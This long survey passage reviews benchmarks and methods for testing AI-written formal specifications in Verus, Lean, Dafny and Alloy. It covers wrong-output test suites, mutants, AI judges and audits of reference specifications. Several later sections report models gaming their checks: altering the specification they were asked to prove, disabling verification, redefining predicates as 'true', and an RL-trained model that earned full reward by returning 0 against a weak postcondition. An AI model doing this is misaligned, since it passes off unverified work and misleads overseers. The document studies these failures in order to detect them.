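Because the tests execute each specification, it must stay within the part of the Verus language that the compiler supports, and a correct specification outside that part can fail. For at least 86% of the tasks, some model wrote a specification that passed every case, so those tasks can be solved within the supported language. The results don't show whether the remaining tasks can be.

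### Results under a budget

Each agent was limited to $2.50, 75 minutes and 400 model calls per task. A task counted as solved only if the specification classified every case correctly. The table gives the share of tasks solved, the share that would be solved if only valid inputs and correct outputs counted, and the average share of cases passed in each group.

| Model | Solved | Solved, accept cases only | Valid inputs accepted | Correct outputs accepted | Invalid inputs rejected | Wrong outputs rejected |
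|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% | 92.6% | 89.2% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% | 91.0% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% | 35.0% | 31.5% | 32.9% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 37.8% | 38.0% | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% | 37.5% | 29.7% | 35.0% | 28.8% |

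GPT-5.3-Codex's score falls from 77% to 58% once the cases its specifications must reject are counted, because 109 of them accepted everything they should but also permitted something wrong. The model trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by six points on accept cases alone and by 20 on the full suite, so a benchmark built only from official tests would have made the two look much closer.

Many of the errors are omissions. For the stick problem, the rectangle must also have the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is its perimeter and S is its area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles on this value but never used it, so its postcondition accepted any rectangle that the sticks could form. Kimi K2.6's postcondition checked only that the four lengths made two equal pairs, so it accepted 12, 12, 1 and 1 when the only sticks available were 1, 1, 10000 and 10000.

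Preconditions tend to omit guarantees that a problem statement mentions only in passing. In problem 1028C, the task is to find a point that lies in at least n−1 of n given rectangles, and the statement guarantees that such a point exists. The preconditions from GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the coordinates but omitted this guarantee, so both accepted a hack with three separate rectangles. No point lies in two of those rectangles, so no program could meet a correct postcondition on that input.

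Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a postcondition that rejected a correct answer. Problem 2074D is to count the points with whole-number coordinates that lie inside a set of circles. The postcondition recomputed the count by sorting and merging intervals, and it got the wrong result for five identical circles of radius 2, where the correct answer is 13. Claude Opus 4.6's postcondition counted the points one column at a time and passed every case.

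### Right code, wrong specification

A model might write a bad specification because it does not understand the problem. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex solve the same problems in Python. They used only problems with one correct answer per input, to avoid rejecting correct solutions. Among the problems where the model's specification had failed, 187 met this condition and had a Python solution to score. The model solved 153 of them (82%).

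The model understood most of these problems well enough to program them, but it writes Python far more often than Verus, and some of its specifications failed only because they did not compile. A specification also has to say which inputs are invalid, whereas a program can ignore them. For example, a Python solution to the rectangle problem doesn't need to mention the promise that both models left out. The 82% therefore shows that correct code is poor evidence of a correct specification, but it doesn't measure how much harder specifications are to reason about.

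### An AI judge against executed tests

An easier way to check specifications is to ask a language model whether they match the task. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications this way, giving it the problem statement and a few official tests with each one. Of its 581 specifications, 527 compiled. Of those, 336 passed the test suite and 191 failed. The model accepted 310 of the 336, but it also accepted 49 of the 191 faulty ones (26%).

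Overall, the judge passed 68% of the specifications that compiled, and the tests passed 64%. They disagreed on 75 specifications, but the pass rates were close because errors in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. About one in seven of the specifications that the judge approved had a fault that a test could demonstrate.

The other 26 disagreements are harder to interpret because the judge rejected specifications that had passed every test, and in some cases it may have detected a fault that no test exposed. The experiment also covers only a model judging its own work. A different judge might do better because it may be less likely to repeat the model's misreadings.

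### What the scores leave open

Compile errors lower the scores of weaker models, because a file that doesn't compile can fail in all four groups at once, however good its logic. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, such errors were the most common outcome in several groups. Claude Opus 4.6 has similar averages in all four groups, between 65% and 71%, which may mean that many of its runs produced no usable specification. GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, scored well on the accept cases and lower on the reject cases, as one would expect from weak specifications.

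The budget also affects the ranking. Providers charge different prices for reused text and respond at different speeds, so some models can do more work than others within the limits of $2.50 and 75 minutes. A low score under these limits does not show what a model could do with more money.

A task fails if any of its cases fails, and the average task has 234 cases. This rule is far stricter than the 0.75 threshold in Spec-Harness, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable. It also makes a single run an unreliable guide to which tasks a model can solve. GPT-5.3-Codex had similar scores in three runs of the full benchmark (57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%), but of the 439 tasks it solved at least once, it solved only 202 in all three runs.

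To see whether more cases would have helped, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what a smaller suite would have caught. Suppose a group has T cases and a faulty specification passes P of them. A random sample of k cases then exposes the fault with probability

1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 29 wrong outputs, the median for a task, and a fault that only one of them exposes, a sample of ten finds it 34% of the time. If three of them expose it, the figure is 73%.

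Most of the resulting curves flatten after a few dozen cases per group, though for correct outputs some models' curves keep rising until about 50 to 75 cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the suite captures most of the failures that these groups of cases can expose. That qualification is necessary because they calculate detection rates using only specifications that the full suite had already failed. Each curve must therefore reach 100% by the time it includes every case, and a fault that no hack exposes is never counted. The flat curves show that these attacks are finding few new errors, but the specifications may still contain others.

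Competitors also aimed their hacks at programs, looking for inputs on which a particular piece of code would fail. The wrong outputs are whatever that code produced, so the tests can miss a wrong output that a specification permits if no competitor's program returned it.

### Mutants in place of human attacks

Few tasks outside programming contests come with a record of attacks, so most researchers make their own wrong cases. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (August 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues altered the reference programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. They swapped operators and constants, had a language model add subtler bugs, and kept ten wrong outputs per task from the altered programs.

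The specifications are in Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a tool that checks proofs written by a person or an AI system. For each correct output, a language model had to write a proof that the specification accepts it. Specifications that passed this stage went on to the reject stage, which tested them against wrong outputs. Across six models, 107 specifications were tested against a total of 1,070 wrong outputs, and the stage removed none of the specifications. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for example, had 46 specifications before the reject stage and 46 after it.

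Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that a specification which accepts every correct output is usually tight enough, at least for simple programs. This may be true of HumanEval, but the reject stage was also lenient. A language model first judged whether the specification accepted the wrong output, and tried to prove acceptance only if it judged that it did. A wrong output that the specification accepted would therefore count as rejected if the model misjudged it or couldn't find the proof. The same model had already proved that each specification accepted every correct output, so it could evidently write proofs about them, which makes the rejections more credible. Still, a rejection here rests on an AI judgement or a failed proof, while Verus-SpecGym requires a proof of rejection or a run that returns false.

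The prover also limits the overall scores. Gemini 3 Pro Preview could complete the proofs for every correct output on only 50 of the 164 specifications written by experts. Its result of 46 on its own specifications is therefore close to the most this method could show, and gives little evidence of how many of the others were wrong.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) used mutants to evaluate a method for deciding which specifications to trust. Voting, which samples many specifications and keeps the most common meaning, can fail because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. One task was to find the last position in a list where an entry is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Of 30 specifications by Qwen3.6-Flash, only five were correct and eight shared an error that always permitted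 −1, so voting chose the wrong meaning.

The alternative is to make the model express the task in two ways. A program cuts ten sampled specifications into fragments and builds two small languages from them, so that the same formula has a different structure in each. The model then writes new specifications in both languages, and the method accepts a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one in the other language. Having to build the formula differently is meant to make the model less likely to repeat an error.

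Dai and colleagues tested the accepted specifications on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, with 779 mutants written by GPT-5.5. For LiveCodeBench, a set of harder contest problems, they used 2,587 wrong programs, 1,618 of them real failed submissions. On LiveCodeBench, averaged over three model settings, 57% of the specifications that the two languages agreed on passed all the checks, compared with 43% of those accepted by voting. Requiring agreement led to an accepted specification for only 9% of the tasks, compared with 49% for voting. Agreement between the languages is thus better evidence than a vote, but many of the specifications accepted this way are still wrong.

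The study also offers limited evidence on human errors as test material. Specifications that the models wrote directly, and that accepted every correct output, rejected 78% to 87% of the mutants on HumanEval+ and 43% to 81% on LiveCodeBench, depending on the model. This fits the finding by Endres and colleagues that failed attempts are harder to catch than deliberate errors. But the LiveCodeBench tasks are also harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the errors' source. Verus-SpecGym does not isolate that effect either, because Agarwal and colleagues did not score the same specifications against mutants.

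Hacks have a clear advantage over the mutants in both studies because they include invalid inputs. A mutant produces a wrong output for an input that is supposed to be valid, so neither suite of mutants could have caught the missing promise in the rectangle problem.

### Executable postconditions with a proof

Verus-SpecGym runs compiled specifications without proving that they match the originals. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds such a proof. It uses Lean, another proof assistant, and gives each task two postconditions. One defines a correct output, and the other computes whether a given output is correct. Once somebody has proved that the two agree for every valid input and every output, testing the executable version also tests the other, and any number of cases can run without further proofs.

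The researchers built 3,037 tasks this way from programming exercises on the website LeetCode. Lean could derive the executable version automatically for 35.5% of them, and a language model wrote it for the rest. After the specifications had passed the tests and the AI judges, the researchers tried to prove the theorem for every task. These attempts exposed errors in 31 tasks (1.0%). In 19 of those, the error was in the postcondition that never runs, so no test could have found it.

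The proof can't detect an error that both postconditions share. An expert checked 300 of the tasks against their descriptions and found errors in 21. In nine of those, both postconditions reflected the same misunderstanding. A proof that the reference program meets its specification exposed one more faulty task. The expert review found errors at about seven times the rate of the equivalence proofs, but it covered every part of the task, not only the postconditions.

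Wang, Yuan and colleagues also tested newer models than the Verus-SpecGym study did. On the 300 reviewed tasks, Claude Opus 5 wrote an acceptable specification on the first try for 57.7%, Kimi K3 for 43.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol for 29.8%. With four tries, the figures were 81.3%, 83.7% and 59.7%. The two studies use different languages and rules, so these numbers do not show whether models have improved or declined since Verus-SpecGym. In this study, AI judges must also approve each specification, and they reject those that merely restate an algorithm.

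The prompts for these tasks included test cases, which can greatly affect scores. On a second benchmark, Verina, which has 189 Lean problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's first-try score rose from 42.1% to 85.1% when the prompt included the tests, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 77.8% to 86.2%. The tests may have cleared up real ambiguities in the problems, or the models may have fitted their specifications to the tests. Because the scores are consistent with both explanations, there is good reason to withhold test cases, as Verus-SpecGym does.

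Running a test takes little compute, so Wang, Yuan and colleagues also used test results as a reward for training. Their 27-billion-parameter model scored 65.7% on the first try, higher than any of the larger commercial models they tested. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 of the trained models' specifications that had passed every check and found errors in ten, all in the definition of a valid input. Invalid inputs are also the rarest cases in Verus-SpecBench, where half the tasks have 12 or fewer.

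## Testing the reference specifications that benchmarks rely on

Verus-SpecBench uses no reference specifications, but most benchmarks score a generator against specifications that experts wrote or approved, so an error in the reference can cause an error in the score. Xie and colleagues tested the reference specifications in VeriContest, their collection of Rust contest problems, and counted the corrections. Their count gives some idea of how common such errors are.

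The benchmark appeared in May 2026 and has 1,006 problems, 722 from LeetCode and 284 from Codeforces. Each problem comes with a specification, a program that the website's judge accepted, and a Verus proof that the program meets the specification. Four experts wrote the first problems by hand. A partly automated process produced the rest, and at least two experts independently reviewed each of those, spending about seven minutes per problem on average.

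The proof would fail if the postcondition rejected the program's own answers, but it could still succeed if the postcondition were too weak. Xie and colleagues also dropped 354 problems that they could not verify within their budget, which would have favored problems with weak postconditions because those are easier to prove.

### Wrong outputs in three stages

The tests start from correct input-output pairs. For each problem, a language model wrote an input generator, and Verus proved that every input it produces satisfies the precondition. Some generators aim for variety, and others target cases likely to cause errors, such as duplicates, extreme values and lists of minimal length. The accepted program supplies the output for each input.

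The first wrong outputs come from flawed programs. A model reads the problem and the verified solution, then writes five versions, each with a different kind of subtle bug, such as a wrong starting value or a missing edge case. A version is kept only if it gets some of the correct pairs right and some wrong. Next, the tool cargo-mutants makes small syntactic changes to the solution, such as swapping an operator or negating a condition. These two stages supply up to eight wrong outputs for every correct one. Correct outputs are then altered directly to bring the ratio up to ten. Numbers change sign or shift by up to 100, strings lose a character, and lists get reversed or sorted. The median problem has 2,610 wrong outputs.

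An output counts as wrong here if it differs from the accepted program's output. Some of the contest problems have several right answers, so a correct output can be counted as wrong.

### Post2Exe

A tool called Post2Exe converts a postcondition into an ordinary Rust program, which then runs on the correct and wrong pairs. This is similar to the compiled specifications in Verus-SpecGym, except that the specifications being tested are the benchmark's own.

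LeetCode 34 is a typical case. The input is a sorted list and a target number, and the output is the target's first and last positions, or [−1,−1] if the target is not in the list. At first, the postcondition accepted outputs such as [−9,−8]. The finished version has nine clauses. Seven of them cover what must be true if a position is −1 and what must be true if it is 0 or more, but they place no condition on values such as −2 or −9, so on their own they accept such outputs whenever the target is in the list. The two extra clauses reject these outputs by requiring each position to be either −1 or at least 0.

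The table applies the clauses to the list [5,7,7,8,8,10] with target 8, where positions count from 0.

| Output | How it arises | Without the two clauses | Finished postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3,4] | correct answer | accepts | accepts |
| [2,3] | subtract 1 from both | rejects | rejects |
| [4,3] | swap | rejects | rejects |
| [0,4] | replace one entry with 0 | rejects | rejects |
| [−3,−4] | negate both | accepts | rejects |

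Of the alterations that Xie and colleagues give for lists of integers, only negation exposes the gap in this example, and it does so only for some inputs. If the target were at positions 1 to 3, negation would give [−1,−3], which the clauses about −1 reject. This is a good reason to use many inputs and many kinds of alteration.

### What testing found after expert review

Post2Exe could convert 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and the tests showed that 60 of those 854 (7.0%) were too weak. The experts had missed these 60 errors in their earlier review, which led to 45 corrections.

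Most of the other 152 postconditions could not be converted because they cover infinitely many values or all possible sequences, which a program cannot enumerate. Two experts read all 152 and found 13 more (8.6%) that were too weak. The experts had initially disagreed about 21 postconditions, including 10 of the 13 weak ones.

One disputed case was LeetCode 1276, which asks how many burgers of two sizes would use up given numbers of tomato and cheese slices exactly. The answer is a list of two counts, or an empty list if no combination works. The specification required that a solution exist whenever the list had two entries, but it didn't require the list to have two entries whenever a solution existed. A program could therefore satisfy it by always returning an empty list. The correction replaced "implies" with "if and only if".

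Wrong outputs can't test a precondition, so two experts also reviewed every precondition. They disagreed on 13, all of which needed correcting. Only one of the others did. In this project, at least, checking where reviewers disagreed was an easy and fairly reliable way to find faulty preconditions.

In total, Xie and colleagues corrected 132 specifications, or 13.1% of the benchmark. They don't claim to have found every error, and some weak postconditions probably remain. In the VerusEval experiment, where the researchers knew which postconditions were loose, testing with wrong outputs failed to detect about a fifth of them. Post2Exe also fails more often on harder problems. It could not convert 5.3% of the postconditions for easy LeetCode problems, 18.0% for hard ones, and 41% for the harder Codeforces problems.

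### How the models were scored

Xie and colleagues tested ten models on the finished benchmark. GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, had the highest score on all four main tasks, but a different checker scored each task.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | What the model received | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 97.51% | problem description | the correct pairs, with a one-second limit on each |
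| Specification | 57.16% | problem description | proofs for the precondition, tests for the postcondition |
| Proof | 13.82% | reference specification and program | Verus, with any change to the specification or program counted as a failure |
| End to end | 6.76% | problem description | all three kinds of check |

For the specification task, the generated precondition must be equivalent to the reference. If P is the reference and P̂ the generated version, both of these must hold for every input x:

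- P(x) ⇒ P̂(x), so the generated precondition excludes no valid input
- P̂(x) ⇒ P(x), so it admits no invalid one

GPT-5.5 writes the proofs, with up to five rounds of repair, and Verus checks them. Current models can't reliably prove that two postconditions are equivalent, so Post2Exe converts the generated postcondition into executable code and runs it on the correct and wrong pairs. If the precondition proof or the conversion fails, experts compare the generated specification with the reference by hand.

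GPT-5.5's 57% score partly reflects how well it writes Verus syntax. Syntax errors made up 72.3% of its failures, or about 31% of all the problems. Of the specifications that parsed, about 83% were correct. The models had one attempt, with a single worked example in the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.56% under these conditions but 77.8% in Verus-SpecGym, where it could run Verus and revise its work. The problems and scoring rules also differ, so access to tools may not explain the whole gap.

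When GPT-5.5's specifications had correct syntax but still failed, the precondition was at fault more often than the postcondition. For LeetCode 34, the reference precondition requires a sorted list with at most 100,000 entries and values between -1 billion and 1 billion. Under the strict equivalence rule, a model fails if it omits any of these requirements.

The proof score also comes from a single attempt. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 reached 48.5% after ten rounds of repair using Verus's error messages. On the full set, 36% of its proof failures occurred because it had changed the specification or the program it was supposed to verify.

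The end-to-end task shows why the specification needs its own check. For LeetCode 34, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct binary search and proved it against a postcondition that required only that the result have two entries. Verus accepted the proof and the program passed every test; only the specification check rejected the attempt.

An uncorrected reference would have distorted some of these scores more than others. The tests for a generated postcondition take their outputs from the accepted program, so a weak reference postcondition has little effect on those scores. It matters more in the task where the model writes code from the reference specification alone. Under the early version of the specification for LeetCode 34, a program that returned [−9,−8] whenever the target was present would have met every stated condition but failed the tests. A weak reference would also have made the proof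 task easier.

### Random tests of Lean specifications

Outside researchers have tested the reference specifications of other benchmarks. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng and Sergey, 2026), a post on the blog *Proofs and Intuitions*, examines two Lean benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. It uses *property-based testing*, in which a program generates random values and looks for one that violates a stated property. Programmers normally use this method to test code against a specification they trust, but Feng and Sergey used it to test the specifications themselves.

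Given an input i and its intended output o, the method checks three properties:

- *Admissibility*: pre(i) holds.
- *Soundness*: post(i, o) holds.
- *Uniqueness*: post(i, o′) fails for every other output o′.

The first two need only one evaluation each. For a task with a single right answer, uniqueness corresponds to strength, and a Lean library called Plausible searches for an o′ that violates it. Random outputs seldom work. One CLEVER task converts a number to binary and puts "db" at both ends, so that 32 becomes "db100000db", and a random string would almost never have that form. The method therefore also tries small changes to the intended output. For the input 0, changing one character of "db0db" gives "db/db", which the specification also accepts. The specification converts each character to a digit by subtracting the character code of "0", and Lean rounds negative results up to 0 in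 such subtractions, so "/" counts as a zero.

A VERINA task closely resembles LeetCode 34, and its specification had much the same fault. The task is to find the last position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. The postcondition had one clause for results of 0 or more and another for −1, so −2 satisfied it on every input. It also accepted 0 as the position of the number 0 in an empty list, because Lean returns a default value of 0 when a program looks up an entry that does not exist. Testers can find both errors by adding 1 to the correct answer, −1, and subtracting 1 from it. Feng and Sergey repaired the specification by requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the length of the list.

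Testing flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of 104 in CLEVER, or about 10% overall. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same audit in more detail. Only 16 of the 18 problems in CLEVER were weak postconditions. Another was a possibly incorrect specification, and the last was a bug in a reference program, which computed a running maximum starting from 0 and so failed on lists that begin with a negative number. The paper gives CLEVER's rate as 11.2%, which is 18 out of all 161 specifications, but only 104 converted cleanly into a form the tool could test, so the rate among those tested was 17%.

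The VERINA team acknowledged the errors and fixed nearly all of them, and the CLEVER team acknowledged all 18, so the tests evidently raised few false alarms, if any. The number of weak specifications that the tests missed is unknown.

According to *Verina* (2025), each reference specification in the benchmark had already passed a suite of correct and wrong cases that together execute all of the reference code. But code coverage is a poor guide to whether such a suite can expose a weak specification. For example, no line of the program corresponds to the rule that a position must not be −2, so a suite can execute every line without testing that rule.

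### What a faulty reference does to a score

Feng and colleagues also generated their own specifications for 188 VERINA problems and compared them with the references. Aristotle, an AI system that writes Lean proofs, proved 150 of them equivalent. The researchers inspected the other 38 by hand:

| Reason for the mismatch | Number |
|---|---|
| Error in the reference | 16 |
| Slightly different but acceptable precondition | 14 |
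| Ambiguous problem description | 3 |
| Generated postcondition stricter than the task requires | 2 |
| Generated specification wrong | 3 |

The generator would score 80% if equivalence to the reference were the only criterion. The researchers judged that it captured the intended meaning in 97% of cases, but they were assessing their own system and were lenient about preconditions. The rule in VeriContest would have failed the 14 cases where the preconditions differed. Even if those 14 counted as errors, the faulty references alone would have lowered the generator's score by more than eight points.

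This experiment also shows the limits of random testing, which caught only two of the seven faulty generated specifications that had passed review by a language model. The three that were plainly wrong rejected correct outputs in unusual cases, which the model-written test inputs did not include. Altering outputs more cleverly would not have helped, because exposing these errors required an input with a correct output that the specification rejected.

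### Testing compared with proof

Swamy and Lahiri's proof-based tests serve a similar purpose. A successful proof rules out every other output for the tested input, while random testing rules out only the outputs it tries. A failed proof does not show that the specification is too weak, but a counterexample such as "db/db" does.

The work needed to complete these proofs depends on the language. In Dafny, Verus and F\* (the language Swamy and Lahiri used), solvers complete many of them within milliseconds. In Lean, a person or an AI prover has to do more of the work. Feng and Sergey found that a budget large enough for dozens of proof-based tests in Dafny would barely cover three or four in Lean.

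In the VERINA audit, random testing found 13 problems in nine minutes on a laptop. The equivalence proofs took about eight hours and brought the total to 16. Unlike random testing, an equivalence proof covers every input and requires a second specification to compare with. It would make sense to run the tests first and attempt proofs only for specifications that pass.

The uniqueness check, like Lahiri's stricter check, rejects correct specifications for tasks with several right answers. Feng and Sergey suggest checking instead whether any two accepted outputs are equivalent under a user-supplied definition. The method also cannot detect whether a specification merely restates an algorithm.

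### Test cases written from the requirement

All these methods need correct outputs, which VeriContest gets from an accepted program. Someone writing a first specification may not have a program yet. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) asked whether a language model could write the tests from the requirement alone. They used Alloy, a language for describing structures such as which people teach or take which courses. In this example, a test fully describes one small arrangement of people and courses and records whether the specification should allow it.

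GPT-5 wrote three positive and three negative tests for each of 43 requirements, and 247 of the 258 tests (96%) were valid. When the prompt included no example tests, only 46% were valid, mostly because of syntax errors.

Cunha and Macedo then ran the tests on thousands of wrong specifications submitted by users of a teaching website, many of them students. With one test of each kind, the suites missed an average of 38% of the wrong specifications per requirement. The share fell to 17% with two of each kind, 10% with three and 6% with five. These averages exclude requirements for which any test was invalid, between 2 and 9 of the 43 depending on the size of the suite, so they probably make the method look better than it is.

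One requirement was that only students can be enrolled in courses. The most common wrong answer from students was that no professor is enrolled. These differ because in this model a person can be both a professor and a student, or neither. A test with an enrolled person who is neither would expose the error, as would one with an enrolled professor who is also a student. A search that used the known wrong specifications showed that, for most requirements, two well-chosen tests of each kind would catch all the wrong specifications, but the person writing the tests does not have those specifications to work from.

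Negative tests were harder to write. Over three runs, 14 tests contradicted the correct specification, and 13 of them were negative. A wrong negative test makes a correct specification look too weak. Nine of the 13 concerned the requirement that a professor cannot teach colleagues. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, as many students had, but in the reference it meant professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 made this mistake in all three runs, so asking it for more tests would probably not have revealed the mistake.

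## Programs that pass a verifier without a meaningful specification

The builders of a benchmark can review its specifications before anyone relies on them, but when a generator writes the specification, program and proof together, the verifier may accept the result before anyone has read the specification. Vempaty and colleagues ran into this problem while building VCG, a system of seven AI agents that turns a request into a Dafny specification, a program and a proof, then translates the program into Python or Rust. In an internal audit of components that Dafny had accepted, about 27% had no postcondition that mentioned the specification written for them. In one case, the specification defined the right result, but the program's postcondition required only a result of at least 0, so Dafny accepted a program that returned 0.

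### Three questions about a verified program

Their study splits the question of whether a program is "verified" into three:

1. Did the verifier accept the program?
2. Does the program's postcondition refer to the specification written for the task?
3. Does that specification capture the request?

The second question arises because VCG keeps the specification in a separate file. The file defines functions and *predicates*, which are named true-or-false conditions, and the program's postcondition is supposed to use them. Vempaty and colleagues check this with what they call the ensures-binding gate, after Dafny's keyword for a postcondition. For a program with postconditions E₁, ..., Eₙ and a specification file S, the gate accepts if

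n ≥ 1, and at least one Eᵢ contains the name of a predicate or function defined in S

The gate only reads the text of the program, so it needs no solver and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component.

Two short programs for the list-maximum task show how the answers can differ. In both, the specification file defines a predicate called MaxCorrect. The first program defines it correctly but has no postcondition, so Dafny never uses the predicate. The second program uses MaxCorrect as its postcondition, but the predicate accepts any non-negative number. In either case, Dafny would accept a program that returns 0. The table also includes two sound alternatives.

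| Definition of MaxCorrect | Program's postcondition | Passes the gate | Rules out 0 for [5,3,7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| in the list and at least every element | none | no | no |
| at least 0 | MaxCorrect | yes | no |
| in the list and at least every element | the same condition, written out in full | no | yes |
| in the list and at least every element | MaxCorrect | yes | yes |

The third row shows the gate's main weakness, which is that it rejects a good postcondition because the program states the condition directly instead of using its name. Failing the gate is therefore a reason to look at a specification, but it doesn't prove that the specification is empty. The gate would also pass a predicate defined as "true".

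### An earlier pipeline with few postconditions

The first experiment used the chatbot design from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula, 2025). The chatbot writes and verifies a Dafny program that the user doesn't see, then gives the user a Python translation. Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt the chatbot with Claude Opus 4.7 and generated ten samples for each problem in three Python benchmarks. The last two columns give shares of the accepted samples.

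| Benchmark | Samples | Accepted by Dafny | Any postcondition | Postcondition tied to a named predicate or function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains most of this. Its examples, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original paper, show a method with no postcondition, followed by test cases written as "expect" statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. A program that always returns 0 would therefore verify even if a test case expected 7 for [5,3,7]. Dafny still proves other properties of such a program, such as termination.

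Vempaty and colleagues criticize the practice of summarizing the pipeline by its acceptance rate. They do not blame the pipeline itself for the missing postconditions, because its prompt never asked for them. That seems fair for the benchmark runs, but Li and colleagues described their aim as checking programs against a specification agreed with the user. Their main example, a variant of the Fibonacci sequence, has a postcondition that ties the result to a named function, so readers could reasonably have expected similar postconditions in the other programs.

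Ordinary tests found errors in many of the accepted programs. Of the 1,640 HumanEval samples, 92.6% passed the benchmark's own tests and 77.4% passed the larger HumanEval+ suite, so at least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs failed a test. On HumanEval's own tests, 80.2% of samples with a postcondition passed, compared with 94.2% of those without one. The other two benchmarks show smaller gaps in the same direction. The model may write postconditions mainly for harder problems, so these gaps don't show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

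How often postconditions are missing depends heavily on the pipeline. In the Java study by Misu and colleagues, about 23% of accepted specifications had no postcondition. Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 accepted Verus programs and found only 104 (1.5%) with a precondition that no input meets or a postcondition that every output meets. But 1,672 (23.6%) failed at least one input-output case. A check for empty specifications alone would have missed at least 1,568 (94%) of those.

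Only 42.3% of the accepted programs passed both of these checks and matched the reference specification. That figure may be too low, because 2,083 of the programs failed only the comparison with the reference, and a failed proof there does not show that the specifications actually differ. Acceptance rates were also a poor way to compare generators. With the same model, one workflow produced results that Verus accepted for 20.6 percentage points more tasks than another, but the rates at which their specifications matched the reference differed by at most half a percentage point.

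### When every proof is tied to a specification

For the second experiment, Vempaty and colleagues turned to VCG, which runs the gate while it repairs failed proofs. All 18,008 components that it delivered as verified pass the gate. The researchers then ran hidden tests on the Rust programs in which every component was verified:

| Benchmark | Samples | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
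|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

These failures may occur because the specification does not capture what was requested. They may also come from errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves. A program may also run out of time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues do not report how many failures each cause explains.

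Two other studies show that verified programs can fail tests for reasons other than a weak specification. In the original experiment by Li and colleagues, 17 programs passed verification but failed HumanEval's tests, and about half had a wrong algorithm. The others failed mostly because the prompt was ambiguous or because Dafny's data types did not match Python's. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent wrote verified programs for contest problems, using specifications that the researchers supplied. The researchers translated 127 of the programs into Python and ran the contest tests, and 38 passed. The other 89 all exceeded a time or memory limit. None failed with a wrong answer, though a program that times out may never reach the input that would expose one.

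Vempaty and colleagues also tested VCG's specifications directly. Of the 1,316 programs for VeriContest problems that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's specification checks, which include running the postcondition with Post2Exe. This is better evidence of faulty specifications than the failed tests are, but VeriContest requires the precondition to be equivalent to the reference precondition, so some of the other 781 programs may have specifications that a user would accept.

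The researchers tested their own system and released MBPP-Rust alongside the study. All the main results come from one model. The failure rates show that a program can be proved to meet its specification and still fail its tests, but not how much the proofs helped. Measuring that would require a comparison with unverified programs for the same problems.

### Screening for empty specifications

Breen and colleagues checked their benchmark of 250 contest problems, translated into Dafny, for empty specifications before giving any to a model. A first check found no missing or trivially true postconditions. They then tried to verify useless programs against the specifications, including placeholders and programs that always return a constant or an empty result. A useless program that verified would have exposed a weak specification, but none verified. The constant-output check could run on 234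 of the 250 problems.

On the list-maximum task, this check would catch the postcondition that accepts any non-negative number, because a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. It would miss the postcondition that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element, because no constant satisfies that for every list. An AI judge found subtler faults in 14 specifications (5.6%), and Breen and colleagues corrected them. One of these specifications represented a set of chosen objects as a sequence but allowed the same object to appear twice.

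The agent must also leave the supplied specification unchanged. Breen and colleagues compare the preconditions and postconditions in the agent's submission with the originals, and ban statements that let Dafny skip a proof. An AI reviewer looks for other tricks, such as redefining a predicate as "true".

These protections don't help if the specification itself is weak. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes training a small language model with Dafny's verdict as the reward. A program received no reward if it changed the specification or disabled verification. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one of the five held-out problems with logged outputs, Cowbell Packing, had a postcondition that required only a non-negative result. The model's program returned 0, passed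 the checks for cheating and received the full reward.

In another of the five problems, the postcondition required the result to equal RemainingFarmArea, a function the specification included with a working definition. The model wrote a program that called this function. The program returns the right answer and its postcondition would pass the gate, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can write the algorithm. Five problems are too few to show how much of the reward came from such shortcuts.

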